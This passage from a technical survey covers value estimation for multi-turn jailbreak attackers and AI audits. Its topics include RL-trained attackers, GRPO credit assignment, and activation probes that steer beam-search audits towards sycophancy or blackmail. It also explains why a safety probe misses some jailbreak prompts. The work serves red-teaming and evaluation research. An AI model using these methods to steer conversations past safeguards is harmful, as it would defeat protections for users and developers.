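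During training, the low-level policy writes several candidate prompts. The system usually sends the one with the highest $Q_1$, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it sends another so that the attacker explores. Choosing prompts by $Q_1$ is close to how an auditor would use a prompt-value model.

It isn't entirely clear what the critic scores at this step. $Q_1$ is defined to take a guide, so it would give the same score to every prompt written from that guide and couldn't choose between them. The paper's pseudocode passes the critic the prompt instead of the guide, so in that version the critic estimates the value of a particular prompt before the target replies.

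### What the ablation measures

Belaire and colleagues froze parts of the system during training to test how much each level contributes. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B within five turns.

| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Both levels trained | 75.2% |
| High level frozen | 47.0% |
| Low level frozen | 40.7% |
| No high level | 31.2% |
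| No training | 2.1% |

Training the high level improves the attacker by 28 percentage points, but that doesn't mean the critic's predictions are accurate. Freezing the high level stops its policy from learning, and a better policy could account for the whole gain. Belaire and colleagues also describe the finished attacker as running like an ordinary language model, which suggests that the critic wasn't choosing between candidate prompts in the test.

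A poor critic can still help train a good attacker, since adding the same error to every prediction doesn't change the ranking of candidates. Venkatraman and colleagues note that if policy updates use full returns, errors in the critic make the updates noisier but don't bias them. The one-step target in $Q_1$ depends more on the critic, so a useless critic would probably have hurt this attacker. The 28 points are therefore weak evidence that the critic learned something, but they don't measure how much it learned.

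The ablation's 75.2% success rate matches the paper's result for a target that receives only the latest message, which suggests the ablation used that setting. If so, earlier turns could help the attacker choose its next prompt but couldn't influence the target directly. When the target received the whole conversation, the success rate was 62.5%.

The appendix describes the critics' architecture and plots their training losses, but doesn't compare their predictions with the outcomes of conversations held back from training. A low loss can be misleading when the targets contain the critic's own predictions. Suppose every conversation lasts ten turns and fails, and the critic predicts 0.5 at every turn. With no discounting and a reward only for success, nine of the ten one-step targets are also 0.5 and the last is 0, so the average squared error is 0.025, compared with 0.25 when measured against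 the actual outcomes.

A comparison in the appendix comes closer to testing the critic. In a variant of the attacker that fills in templates, the critic helps pick the words that the next prompt will focus on. Picking words at random made training unstable but performed similarly in the final evaluation. The critic may therefore have done more to stabilize training than to improve the finished attacker's word choices.

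### Comparing groups of conversations

Most recent methods for training language models have no critic. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes critic-free training as the practical default, partly because a full-sized critic uses so much memory. It treats the role of critics as an open question.

The usual alternative is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of conversations for the same harmful request and compares their final scores. In the version that Xiong and colleagues use for TROJail, conversation $i$ with final score $R_i$ gets the credit

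$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}$$

Suppose two of eight conversations succeed, and each success scores 1 and each failure 0. Each success then gets a credit of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the prompts in the successful conversations more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

The group mean is a playout estimate of V at the start of the conversation. It doesn't measure how the value changed at each turn, so every turn in a successful conversation gets the same positive credit, including any that made success less likely. If only 2% of conversations succeed, about 85% of groups of eight contain no success, and a group with identical scores provides no training signal.

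TROJail adds a score for each turn, based on whether the target refused and how relevant its reply was. Xiong and colleagues chose these scores because they tend to accompany successful jailbreaks. The scores are hand-designed substitutes for a value estimate, and a higher score does not guarantee a higher chance of a jailbreak.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, give each turn its own credit with a method called DC-GRPO. They leave out rewards from earlier turns, which the current prompt couldn't have caused, and split the rest into two parts. The first is the judge's score at this turn minus the group's average at the same turn. The second is the total of later scores minus the group's average total. If a conversation scores 0.2 at turn three against an average of 0.3, but its later scores total 1.5 against an average of 0.8, the differences are −0.1 and +0.7. The method divides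 each difference by its standard deviation in the group and takes a weighted sum, so a prompt that sets up a later success can earn positive credit despite a low immediate score.

The credit still depends partly on what happened before the turn, because the conversations in the group have different histories by turn three. Suppose one conversation starts the turn with a value of 0.8 and a clumsy prompt lowers it to 0.6, while the group's average is 0.3. The prompt will usually get positive credit even though it lowered the value. A good critic would compare 0.6 with 0.8 and give the prompt negative credit.

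Attackers trained with DC-GRPO reached an average success rate of about 98%, compared with 86% for TROJail. Two weighting rules gave nearly the same result. As with the hierarchical attacker, these figures measure the attacker's performance, and the method produces no forecast that could be checked for accuracy.

### Credit after the outcome and prediction before it

*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit by removing one earlier exchange from a finished conversation. The method keeps the attacker's last prompt, samples a new final reply from the target, and measures how much the harmfulness falls. In successful attacks, removing a turn made the final reply safe in 47.1% of cases. The other 52.9% of turns were redundant by this test. In failed attacks, removing a turn made the attack succeed in only 5.9% of cases.

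Some turns could appear critical by chance, because the test samples the final reply again. If the last prompt worked 53% of the time regardless of the earlier turns, the test would label 47% of turns critical even though none of them mattered. Resampling the reply without removing anything would show how often the outcome changes by chance.

This kind of credit can't be computed until the conversation ends. At turn three of five, the final prompt and the reply whose harmfulness the method compares don't exist yet. Credit also differs from a forecast. If an attack reaches a value of 0.9 at turn two and stays there, the later turns should get almost no credit, but the correct forecast at each of them is 0.9.

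Some of the paper's other measurements are more useful for prediction. Attacks on Qwen2.5 7B could still succeed after a refusal in the first two of five turns, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open model, rarely succeeded after an early refusal. A refusal at turn two should therefore lower the predicted chance of a jailbreak much more for gpt-oss-20b, and a critic trained only on conversations with Qwen2.5 7B would probably underestimate that drop.

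Critic-free training also generates many scored conversations with a known attacker and target, which can be used to train a critic. But the attacker changes throughout training, so conversations from early stages would give the wrong labels for the finished attacker.

### Critics against sampling in mathematical reasoning

Researchers have tested critics directly on math problems. The state is a problem with a partial solution, and its value is the chance that the model will finish with the correct answer. A program can check that answer, which removes most of the uncertainty about the judge.

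*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of estimating this value for DeepSeekMath 7B on competition problems. One was the critic from PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard training algorithm. The other continued the partial solution several times, nine by default, and averaged the results, as a playout does. The paper treated the average of 256 continuations as the true value, which has a standard error of at most about three percentage points.

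The critic's estimates were much worse at first, but eventually came within 0.05 of that reference for up to 65% of states. Estimates from nine samples were that close for 70% to 90% of states. This is surprisingly good, because nine samples can't produce an estimate within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. The nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. Most of the accurate estimates must therefore come from states where success or failure was already nearly certain.

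The critic did much worse at choosing the best next step. Given five options from the same state, it did about as well as random guessing for most of training and improved only slightly later. Sampling picked the best step with high accuracy throughout.

Yet the critic looked well trained by a standard measure. Its explained variance, the share of variation in outcomes that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can score high on this measure by identifying which problems are easy, even if it can't distinguish a good next step from a bad one.

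The same could happen with jailbreaks. Suppose half of the harmful requests lead to a jailbreak 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that predicts from the request alone would explain 64% of the variance in outcomes. But it would give every candidate prompt for that request the same score, so it couldn't help choose the next prompt. A test of prompt values has to compare different prompts from the same conversation state.

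The critic's errors also grew as the solutions progressed, while estimates from sampling became more accurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic does worse on later steps because they vary more, whereas early steps resemble the training data. If critics for conversations behaved the same way, they would be least reliable in the late turns, where playouts are short and take the least compute.

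Sampling made each round of training up to twice as slow for the 7B model and five times as slow for a 1.1B model. Both models still reached the critic-based method's best accuracy in less total time. This comparison would change for conversations, because every playout also needs prompts from a simulated attacker and scores from a judge.

### Newer critics

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. They trained ordinary critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often Qwen3 8B would solve a problem from a given partial solution. Larger critics weren't reliably better, and results varied sharply between training runs that differed only in random seed. Shan and colleagues argue that a single pass through the network may not allow enough computation for some value functions.

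Their alternative is a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. It was more accurate at every size and improved as it grew. The table shows how often each type of critic picked the best of several continuations.

| Candidates | Random choice | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

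Both critics do better than chance, which the critic in *VinePPO* did not for most of its training. But even the reasoning critic fails to pick the best of eight candidates two times in three. These misses may matter little if the top candidates have similar values. Training with the reasoning critic takes about 2.1 times as much computation per round as standard PPO.

Shan and colleagues also asked GPT-5 for forecasts without training it on outcomes. Its mean squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained reasoning critic, even though the prompt gave the solver's size and average success rate. They attribute the gap to GPT-5's limited information about what the solver could do. A general-purpose model asked to forecast a jailbreak may have the same difficulty, because the outcome depends on the particular attacker and target.

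The mathematical test is easier than predicting a jailbreak in one respect, because adding a step to a solution produces exactly one new state, while the state after a user's prompt also depends on the target's reply. Longer interactive tasks may also be harder to learn. *ProAct* (2026), which trains agents for such tasks, reports that critic estimates vary so much that training often becomes unstable. It uses Monte Carlo estimates to reduce the variation.

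Extra information can make the critic's task easier. Venkatraman and colleagues gave critics information that the policy didn't have, such as the correct answer or the results of other attempts at the same problem. In all four experiments, the policy learned better than with an ordinary critic. The largest gain came in Sudoku, where the critic no longer had to solve the puzzle to tell whether a move was good.

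An auditor could do the same by giving a critic the harmful goal, the attacker's plan and the outcomes of earlier conversations about the same request. Belaire and colleagues' critic already receives the goal. A deployed monitor couldn't use such a critic because it doesn't know the goal.

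## Reading a value from the target model's activations

A critic usually has to run the whole transcript through a language model to produce a single value estimate. The target model has already processed that transcript to write its replies, so Jao and Lampinen's Value Probes method estimates the conversation's value from the activations the target computes anyway.

### Activations and linear probes

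A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each layer changes in turn. These lists are the model's activations. By the middle layers, a token's list also reflects the text before it.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. If the activations were (2, −1, 0.5) and the weights (0.3, 0.1, 0.4), the score would be $0.6-0.1+0.2=0.7$. Real lists have thousands of numbers. To score a passage of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from one layer, a mean-pooled probe averages the lists and applies the weights $w$ to the average:

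$$\hat V=w^{\top}h,\qquad h=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j$$

Training changes only the probe's weights, not the language model's. Running the probe takes very little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its probes use less than one ten-thousandth of the compute of a language-model classifier.

The probes of Kramár and colleagues detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe can forecast a later outcome only if the activations contain information about that outcome. Research on two simpler problems suggests that activations sometimes do.

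In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained small neural networks on the activations of models solving problems, mostly in mathematics, to predict whether the final answer would be correct. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was moderate before the model began its answer and mostly above 0.8 at the end. Predicting a jailbreak this way may be harder. A model solving a problem writes all the remaining steps itself, but in a conversation the attacker writes every second message, and the target's activations can contain information about the attacker's plan only where the text hints at it.

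Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, came closer to estimating the value of a prompt, though only for single prompts. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict which of the resulting prompts would succeed. The probes used only the activations at the prompt's last token, before the target replied. On test sets with equal numbers of successes and failures, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the five target models and at least 70% for the other two.

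In practice, most jailbreak attempts fail. On Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models where the probe's accuracy exceeded 80%, the median attack method worked 4% of the time. At that success rate, if the probe correctly classified 80% of successes and 80% of failures, only about one in seven of the prompts it flagged would succeed.

The predictions also transferred poorly to new attacks. When Kirch and colleagues left one of the ten most successful methods out of training and tested the probes on it, average accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. Only the probes for the Mistral model did consistently better. So a probe may learn what makes particular attack methods work without learning anything general about when a jailbreak will succeed.

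### How Value Probes learn a value

Jao and Lampinen train on audits in which a judge has scored every exchange (one user prompt and the target's reply) from 0 to 1. The auditor can try several next prompts from the same point, so an audit forms a tree. Each node is one exchange, and its children are the exchanges the auditor tried next.

The training label for a node combines its own score with the labels of its children, starting from the ends of the branches and working back. If the node's own score is $r$ and its $m$ children have the labels $y_1,\dots,y_m$, the two versions, with a discount of 0.9, are

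$$V_{\mathrm{mean}}=r+0.9\times\frac{y_1+\dots+y_m}{m},\qquad V_{\max}=r+0.9\times\max(y_1,\dots,y_m)$$

Suppose a node scores 0.1 and its two children, where the audit ends, score 0.2 and 0.6. The node's mean label is $0.1+0.9\times0.4=0.46$ and its maximum label is $0.1+0.9\times0.6=0.64$. The mean label approximates $V^{\pi}$ for the auditor's policy, and the maximum label approximates $V^{*}$.

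The second approximation is rough. An auditor who proposes two prompts has probably missed better ones, which makes the label too low. But each prompt has only one recorded reply, so a lucky reply can make the label too high, as in tree search. If each of two prompts has a 50% chance of getting a reply that scores 1, and otherwise gets one that scores 0, both prompts are worth 0.5, but the higher of the two recorded scores averages 0.75.

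Both versions also mislabel nodes on abandoned branches, which is again the censoring problem from survival analysis. The last node on a branch gets only its own score as its label, even if the auditor just stopped exploring there. A node that scores 0.4 at turn three gets a label of 0.4 if the auditor stops there, but 2.6 if the conversation continues to turn twelve with the same score at every turn. A probe trained on such trees therefore partly learns which branches the auditor chose to continue.

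Jao and Lampinen average the target's activations over the tokens of the latest prompt and reply, and use that average as the probe's input. The target computes these activations with the earlier turns in context, so the average can reflect those turns too. They fit the probe's weights by least squares and pick the layer that works best on separate validation data. Each probe covers one behaviour in one target model, so an auditor needs different probes for blackmail and sycophancy.

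The probe's scores then rank the eight candidates at each turn of the beam search described earlier.

### What the audits found

The main experiment covered 18 behaviours and three sizes of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters). Every beam search ran for 12 turns and used 96 replies from the target model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user. Jao and Lampinen ran ten audits for each combination of method, behaviour and model size.

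The baseline was a standard Petri audit, cut off once the auditor and the target had each used at least as many tokens as in the matching beam search. Waiting for both slightly favours Petri. Afterwards a judge scored every exchange, and each audit's result was its highest score. The table shows the average over all 18 behaviours.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
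| Standard Petri audit | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random selection | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, mean-version probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, maximum-version probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, prompted Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

About two thirds of the improvement from a Petri audit to the maximum-version probe comes from beam search alone. On the 27B model, beam search with random selection raises the average peak from 0.57 to 0.72, and the probe adds another 0.08. The probe itself contributes much less than the headline gain of roughly 50% over standard audits.

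The probes' advantage over random selection seems real. Some behaviours are far easier to bring out than others, so the average peaks have wide confidence intervals, usually about ±0.08 to ±0.10. Comparing two methods one behaviour at a time removes much of this variation. In that comparison, both probes beat random selection by 0.06 to 0.10 at every size, and all six 95% intervals exclude zero.

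The two versions of the probe performed almost equally. The maximum version was ahead by 0.04 on the 4B model, but the differences on the larger models were about 0.01 and could easily be due to chance. With only two proposals per conversation, the mean and the maximum are usually close. Jao and Lampinen also suggest that a linear probe may be too simple to capture the difference, or that noise in the judge's scores may hide it. An audit with more proposals per turn would be a better test because the mean and maximum labels would differ more.

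These averages aren't success rates, since an average peak of 0.80 could mean that 80% of audits reached a score of 1 and the rest stayed at 0, or that every audit peaked at 0.8. Taking the highest of many scores also favours scores that the judge set too high. This bias alone shouldn't favour the probes over random selection, because all the beam searches use 96 replies. It could affect the comparison with Petri if a Petri audit with the same number of tokens contains fewer replies to score.

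### The prompted forecaster

In the last row of the table, Claude Opus 4.8 reads each candidate conversation and forecasts how strongly the target will show the behaviour in the upcoming turns. Opus is instructed to score a conversation highly if the target is softening or accepting the premise, even if the behaviour hasn't appeared yet. It answers with a number from 0 to 100, and the search uses the median of three answers.

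Opus's forecasts were about as useful as the probes. Across the three model sizes and two versions of the probe, the average difference was never more than 0.05, and four of the six intervals included zero. In the other two comparisons, Opus did better than the mean-version probe by 0.05 on the 4B model and worse by 0.05 on the 27B model. On the 27B model, Opus also wasn't clearly better than random selection, with an average advantage of 0.04 and a margin of error of 0.07.

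The two methods differ much more in how much computation they need. Asking Opus for three forecasts for each of 96 candidates adds 288 calls per audit, and each call has to process the conversation. The probe needs one weighted sum per candidate, using activations from the reply the target has just written. This comparison leaves out training the probe, which requires a collection of audits with a judge's score for every exchange. Training is worthwhile if the auditor will use the probe many times, but for one behaviour and a handful of conversations, asking Opus might take less computation.

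The probe also needs access to the target's activations. A developer can get these from its own models, and anyone can get them from a model with published weights, but a customer who uses a model through an API usually receives only text. The prompted forecaster works in that case too.

The comparison may slightly favour the probes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the finished audits in the main experiment. If it also scored the training conversations, the probes learned to predict its scores, including its mistakes, and were then judged on finding replies that it scores highly. Opus had no such training. Shan and colleagues saw a similar effect in mathematics, where GPT-5 forecast another model's success much less accurately than a critic trained on that model's results.

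### Probes trained on another model's conversations

Training a probe for a well-behaved target is hard because its audits contain few examples of the behaviour. Jao and Lampinen therefore tried training on conversations from a weaker model. They took the transcripts and judge scores from audits of Gemma 3 4B and had each larger target process the same text without writing any replies. The probe then learned to predict the 4B model's values from the larger target's activations. In reinforcement learning this is called off-policy training, because the data come from a different model than the one whose values are being estimated.

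These probes worked as well as probes trained on the target's own conversations. On Gemma 3 12B, the maximum version reached an average peak of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the target's own probe. On the 27B model, the two kinds of probe gave the same averages to two decimal places. The differences for individual behaviours averaged 0.011 or less, with margins of error no larger than 0.034.

The probes also transferred to Gemma 4 31B, a model from the next generation. Both versions reached an average peak of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random selection, and beat it on 15 of the 18 behaviours. The comparison didn't include a probe trained on Gemma 4's own conversations. Opus 4.8 replaced Sonnet 4.6 as the judge for these audits, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. But the change of judge makes it less likely that the probes' advantage comes only from learning Sonnet's mistakes.

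The experiment doesn't test transfer to a target that almost never shows the behaviour, which is the case where transfer is most attractive. With random selection, the average peak was 0.74 on the 4B model and 0.72 on both larger Gemma 3 models, so these behaviours seem about equally easy to elicit from the source and the targets.

A transferred probe can also rank conversations correctly while giving the wrong values. Suppose the 4B model shows a behaviour after 40% of one kind of opening and 20% of another, and the new target shows it after 10% and 5%. The probe would still direct the search to the right opening, but its values would overstate the new target's risk by a factor of four. Jao and Lampinen claim only that the estimate remains useful for ranking.

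One interpretation of the successful transfer is that the target's internal state moves in a consistent direction as an auditor pushes it towards a behaviour. But in the transfer experiment, the larger model was processing replies that another model wrote. Its activations may mainly represent what is happening in the text, which any capable model could recognise, rather than its own tendency to give way. Researchers could test this by having an unrelated model process the same conversations and training a probe on its activations. If that probe ranked branches equally well, auditors wouldn't need access to the target's activations.

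Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tried to train detectors when positive examples are rare, without borrowing them from another model. With one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones usually gave better results than using equal numbers of each. For the five best types of probe, this raised the average AUC by 0.045 on spam detection and 0.055 on a test of honesty. Doubling the number of positive examples with ones written by a language model helped roughly as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying the number by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because they began to detect the language model's style. A few successful jailbreaks from the target itself may therefore be enough to train a detector, but a value probe needs more information because it has to learn from the turns before each success.

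### Which tokens the probe uses

Averaging probe scores over an exchange can hide a short but important passage. If ten tokens in a 400-token exchange score 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.025. Kramár and colleagues found that their probes handled long inputs better when they used the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. Value Probes average over one exchange rather than the whole conversation, which limits the problem, but a long reply could still hide a brief sign that the target is about to give in.

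A probe that reads only the last token can miss a signal that was strong earlier in the prompt. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examined 250 jailbreak prompts that a safety probe on Llama 3.1 8B missed at the last token. In 87 of them, the original harmful request appeared word for word inside the longer prompt. The probe's score typically reached 0.998 within that request but fell to 0.174 by the end of the prompt. The sample contains only prompts that the probe missed, so it doesn't show how common such misses are.

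Jao and Lampinen tested only averaging, one discount and one layer per model, because they had limited computing power. Other choices might work better, and a different discount might also make the mean and maximum versions differ.

### Forecasting or detecting

The label for a node includes the judge's score for that node, so a probe can do fairly well by recognising behaviour that is already present, without predicting anything. The audits don't separate recognition from prediction. One way to do so would be to run the beam search with a detector trained only on the current score, which is equivalent to setting the discount to zero in training. If that search found equally strong examples, predicting later scores would have added nothing.

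Detection alone could plausibly explain the gain. A conversation where the target already flatters the user a little may be the best place to look for stronger flattery, and a detector would continue that branch because the flattery is already visible. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the same preference for visible signs might lead it to pick the wrong branch, since the most promising prompts can look harmless.

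The other measure of the probes' accuracy has the same limitation. Jao and Lampinen report a C-index above 0.8 for identifying nodes that the judge flags. The C-index is the share of pairs of flagged and unflagged nodes in which the flagged node gets the higher score, so guessing gives 0.5. But the judge flags a node for behaviour at that node, not for what happens later. To measure forecasting, researchers would have to take nodes where the behaviour hasn't happened yet and check whether those that later lead to it score higher than those that don't.

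Because the probes estimate V and not Q, the auditor has to send every candidate prompt to find out which one is best. A probe could instead use the activations at the end of the user's prompt, as Kirch and colleagues did, and learn to predict the value of the conversation after the reply. The auditor could then send only the four of the eight candidates with the highest predicted values at each turn, which would cut the target replies from 96 to 48. These predictions would be somewhat less accurate because they would be made before the target replied.

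Most of the behaviours also aren't jailbreaks in the usual sense. They come from the default list of Bloom, a tool that generates tests for a chosen behaviour. Meridian Labs' *Behaviors* gives the current list, which has 21 entries, including flattery, political bias, self-promotion and a tone that gets peppier as the conversation goes on. Only a few, such as showing knowledge of cyber, biological or chemical operations, involve something close to the harmful requests that a model is trained to refuse.

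A probe that tracks gradual changes could work well for flattery and still miss a jailbreak that depends on a sharp change. Flattery can increase a little at every turn, which gives the probe a trend to follow. In the successful attacks that Xiong and colleagues studied, the harmfulness score stayed low until the last turn. Jao and Lampinen leave Crescendo-style attacks to future work, and expect that working out which turns contributed to the outcome will matter more for those attacks.

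They also don't report calibration, and the output is a discounted sum, not a probability. To get a probability, someone would have to choose a threshold for the judge's score, count how often conversations with similar probe scores later reach it, and check the result on new conversations.

### A high value with a low peak

The probes learn a discounted sum of scores, but the audit's result is the single highest score. These can favour different branches. Suppose the next three exchanges score 0, 0 and 1 on one branch and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 on another. At the first of the three exchanges, the values are

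$$0+0.9\times0+0.9^2\times1=0.81,\qquad 0.4+0.9\times0.4+0.9^2\times0.4\approx1.08$$

A perfect value estimate therefore ranks the second branch higher, even though its peak score is 0.4 and the first branch's is 1. If the threshold for a jailbreak is 0.7, the search would abandon the only branch that contains one.

The mismatch can grow in longer conversations. Over 12 turns, a branch that scores 0.4 throughout has a value of 2.87 at the first turn. A branch that scores zero until the behaviour fully appears, and 1 from then on, has a first-turn value of 3.08 if the behaviour appears at turn six, so it ranks higher. If the behaviour appears at turn seven, that value falls to 2.49 and the branch that scores 0.4 throughout ranks higher.

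The assumption that the score stays at 1 fits the judge's instructions, which are to rate how strongly the target's replies so far show the behaviour or move towards it. One striking reply at turn three can therefore also raise the scores at turns four and five, even if the target has returned to normal. The discounted sum then counts that reply several times, and counts it more times if it comes earlier.

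Values also depend on how many turns remain. A branch that scores 0.5 at every turn has a value of 3.59 at the first of 12 turns and 0.5 at the last. This doesn't affect the beam search, which compares only candidates at the same turn. But a company that monitored conversations of different lengths couldn't use one cutoff for all of them.

A label that matched the audit's result would be the highest score from a node onwards. If the children's labels are $M_1,\dots,M_m$, the node's label is

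$$M=\max(r,\,M_1,\dots,M_m)$$

This gives 1 and 0.4 for the two three-turn branches, which ranks them in the order the auditor wants. It would still treat lucky replies as if they had been chosen, but it wouldn't count mild behaviour again at every turn. The probes beat random selection despite the mismatch, perhaps because branches with high peaks also tend to have high scores elsewhere. It is unknown how much better they would do with the matching label.

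A sum also gives more weight to mid-range scores, which judges assign least reliably. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) compared automated judges with human labels on 40 transcripts, using a scale from 1 to 10. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus agreed with the human labels most consistently at the low and high ends of the scale. A peak close to the maximum score is therefore fairly reliable, but a sum of many scores around 0.4 out of 1 depends on the range where the judge and people agree least.

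When Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario five times, the results varied most for scenarios with middling average scores and were much more consistent for those that nearly always or almost never produced the behaviour. A value estimate is most useful in the middling scenarios, where the choice of branch is most likely to change the result. However, a single audit also gives the noisiest training labels in these scenarios.

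### Shortcuts in the training data

A probe can score well by detecting something that only accompanies the behaviour in its training data. Before they built Value Probes, Jao and Lampinen tested for this with simpler probes that detected behaviour. They trained these on pairs of conversations, one with the behaviour and a matching one without it, and produced the matching conversation in four ways. The table shows how well each probe did on new pairs made the same way as its training pairs, and on pairs made the other three ways.

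| How the matching conversation was made | AUC, same method | Average AUC, other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Going back to an earlier turn and generating a new continuation | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Making a minimal edit to the reply | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Having another model write the reply | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Generating the reply under a different system prompt | 0.94 | 0.43 |

The two probes that scored best on their own test data (the first column) scored worst on other data, so anyone choosing by that column alone would have picked one of the two worst. When another model wrote the matching replies, the probe apparently learned to tell the two models' styles apart. With a different system prompt, the probe probably learned a difference in reply length.

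Mixing the four kinds of pairs in equal parts raised the average AUC across the four test sets to 0.72, compared with 0.61 for the best single method. No single shortcut works for all the pairs in a mixed set, so the probe is more likely to learn the behaviour itself.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) suggests that activations may contain the information a probe needs even when the probe learns the wrong thing. It broke activations down into the directions in which they vary most, then used labelled examples from the new setting to find 8 to 15 directions that transferred well. A probe trained on the old data but limited to these directions did nearly as well as one trained on the new data. This method still needs labels from the new setting, but the result suggests that choosing the right directions is a large part of the problem.

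Value Probes learn from scored audits, not from matched pairs, so they avoid these shortcuts, but they could still learn others. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the user's prompts, and the probe's average includes the tokens of those prompts. If a certain phrase of Sonnet's usually came just before a high score, a probe that detected the phrase would rank Sonnet's candidates well but might fail with a human attacker who never uses it. Kirch and colleagues found poor transfer between attack methods, which makes this a serious possibility. Tests with several auditors would show whether it happens.

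### Checks for leaked information

Prompts in an audit can also contain information about the experiment itself, such as the name of the behaviour, an identifier for the scenario or the auditor's instructions. If the judge reacts to this, it may give a high score to a conversation about blackmail in which the target didn't blackmail anyone. The probe then learns the inflated scores, and it may also pick up the same information directly from the activations. Jao and Lampinen propose five checks:

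- Remove the behaviour names, scenario identifiers and auditor instructions from a sample of transcripts, judge them again, and compare the scores.
- Give the judge the system prompt and scenario without any of the target's replies. The scores should be close to zero.
- Train the probe on some scenarios and test it on others.
- Train a probe on the opening prompt alone. It should do no better than guessing.
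- Shuffle the behaviour labels between scenarios and train again. A probe that still does well must be using surface features.

They describe these as conditions that an experiment has to meet before its scores can be trusted, but the paper doesn't report the results.

If the C-index compares nodes from different scenarios, a probe could score highly just by learning which scenarios usually produce the behaviour. Recognising the scenario can't help the probe choose between candidates in the beam search, because all the candidates in an audit share a scenario. Xu and colleagues trained their probes by temporal difference partly because a probe that predicts the final result directly can similarly rely on fixed features of the question.

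A leak in the judge could also affect the beam search. If the judge gives higher scores to conversations that merely discuss the behaviour, the probe will steer the search towards them, and the average peak will rise even though the target's behaviour hasn't changed. The first check would reveal this, and so would having people read the highest-scoring transcripts.

The check on the opening prompt needs a different standard when the probe is used to forecast. If one scenario leads to the behaviour in 80% of audits and another in 10%, a good value estimate should already differ between them before the first reply, so better-than-chance accuracy at that point may be legitimate. An auditor needs to know how much the probe improves once it can use the conversation, and whether it can still tell good branches from bad ones within the same scenario.

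## Successor estimates of where a conversation leads

A value probe predicts one behaviour as scored by one judge. If an auditor changes the judge or adds a category of harm, they have to rescore the old conversations and retrain the probe, even though the attacker and target are the same. Successor methods split the estimate into a prediction of what later replies will be like and a set of weights for how harmful each kind of reply is, and only the weights depend on the judge.

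No published work appears to have applied successor features to jailbreaks or other areas of dialogue safety, so their use here is a proposal. The most similar experiments involve software agents, the drift of activations during a conversation, and filters that learn how dialogues develop.

### From future visits to future features

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation and illustrated it with a navigation task. For an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$, it records how often the agent will visit each other state $s'$, and later visits count for less:

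$$M^{\pi}(s,s')=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{1}(s_t=s')\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{s'}M^{\pi}(s,s')\,r(s')$$

If the agent has a 50% chance of being in $s'$ after two steps, a 20% chance after three, and no chance at other times, then with a discount of 0.9 the entry of $M$ for $s'$ is $0.81\times0.5+0.729\times0.2\approx0.55$. Changing the rewards changes the value but not $M$.

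Transcripts almost never repeat, so a table of visits is useless for conversations. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with features, a short list of numbers $\phi$ that describes each step. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, so is the value:

$$r=\phi^{\top}w,\qquad \psi^{\pi}(s,u)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\phi_{t+1}+\gamma\,\phi_{t+2}+\gamma^{2}\phi_{t+3}+\dots\big],\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,u)=\psi^{\pi}(s,u)^{\top}w$$

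In a conversation, $\phi_{t+1}$ would describe the target's reply to the candidate prompt $u$, $\phi_{t+2}$ the reply after that, and so on. The successor features $\psi$ satisfy the same kind of recursion as a value function, so the methods that train a critic can also train $\psi$, using a network with one output per feature instead of a single output.

Suppose two features score each reply from 0 to 1, one for insults and one for dangerous instructions. If the expected instruction scores of the next three replies to prompt D are 0, 0.1 and 0.75, their discounted sum is $0.9\times0.1+0.81\times0.75\approx0.7$. The table gives the discounted sums of both features for prompts C and D, along with each prompt's value under two judges. The first judge treats the two features as equally harmful, and the second gives insults a weight of 0.2.

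| | Insults | Instructions | Value, weights (1, 1) | Value, weights (0.2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
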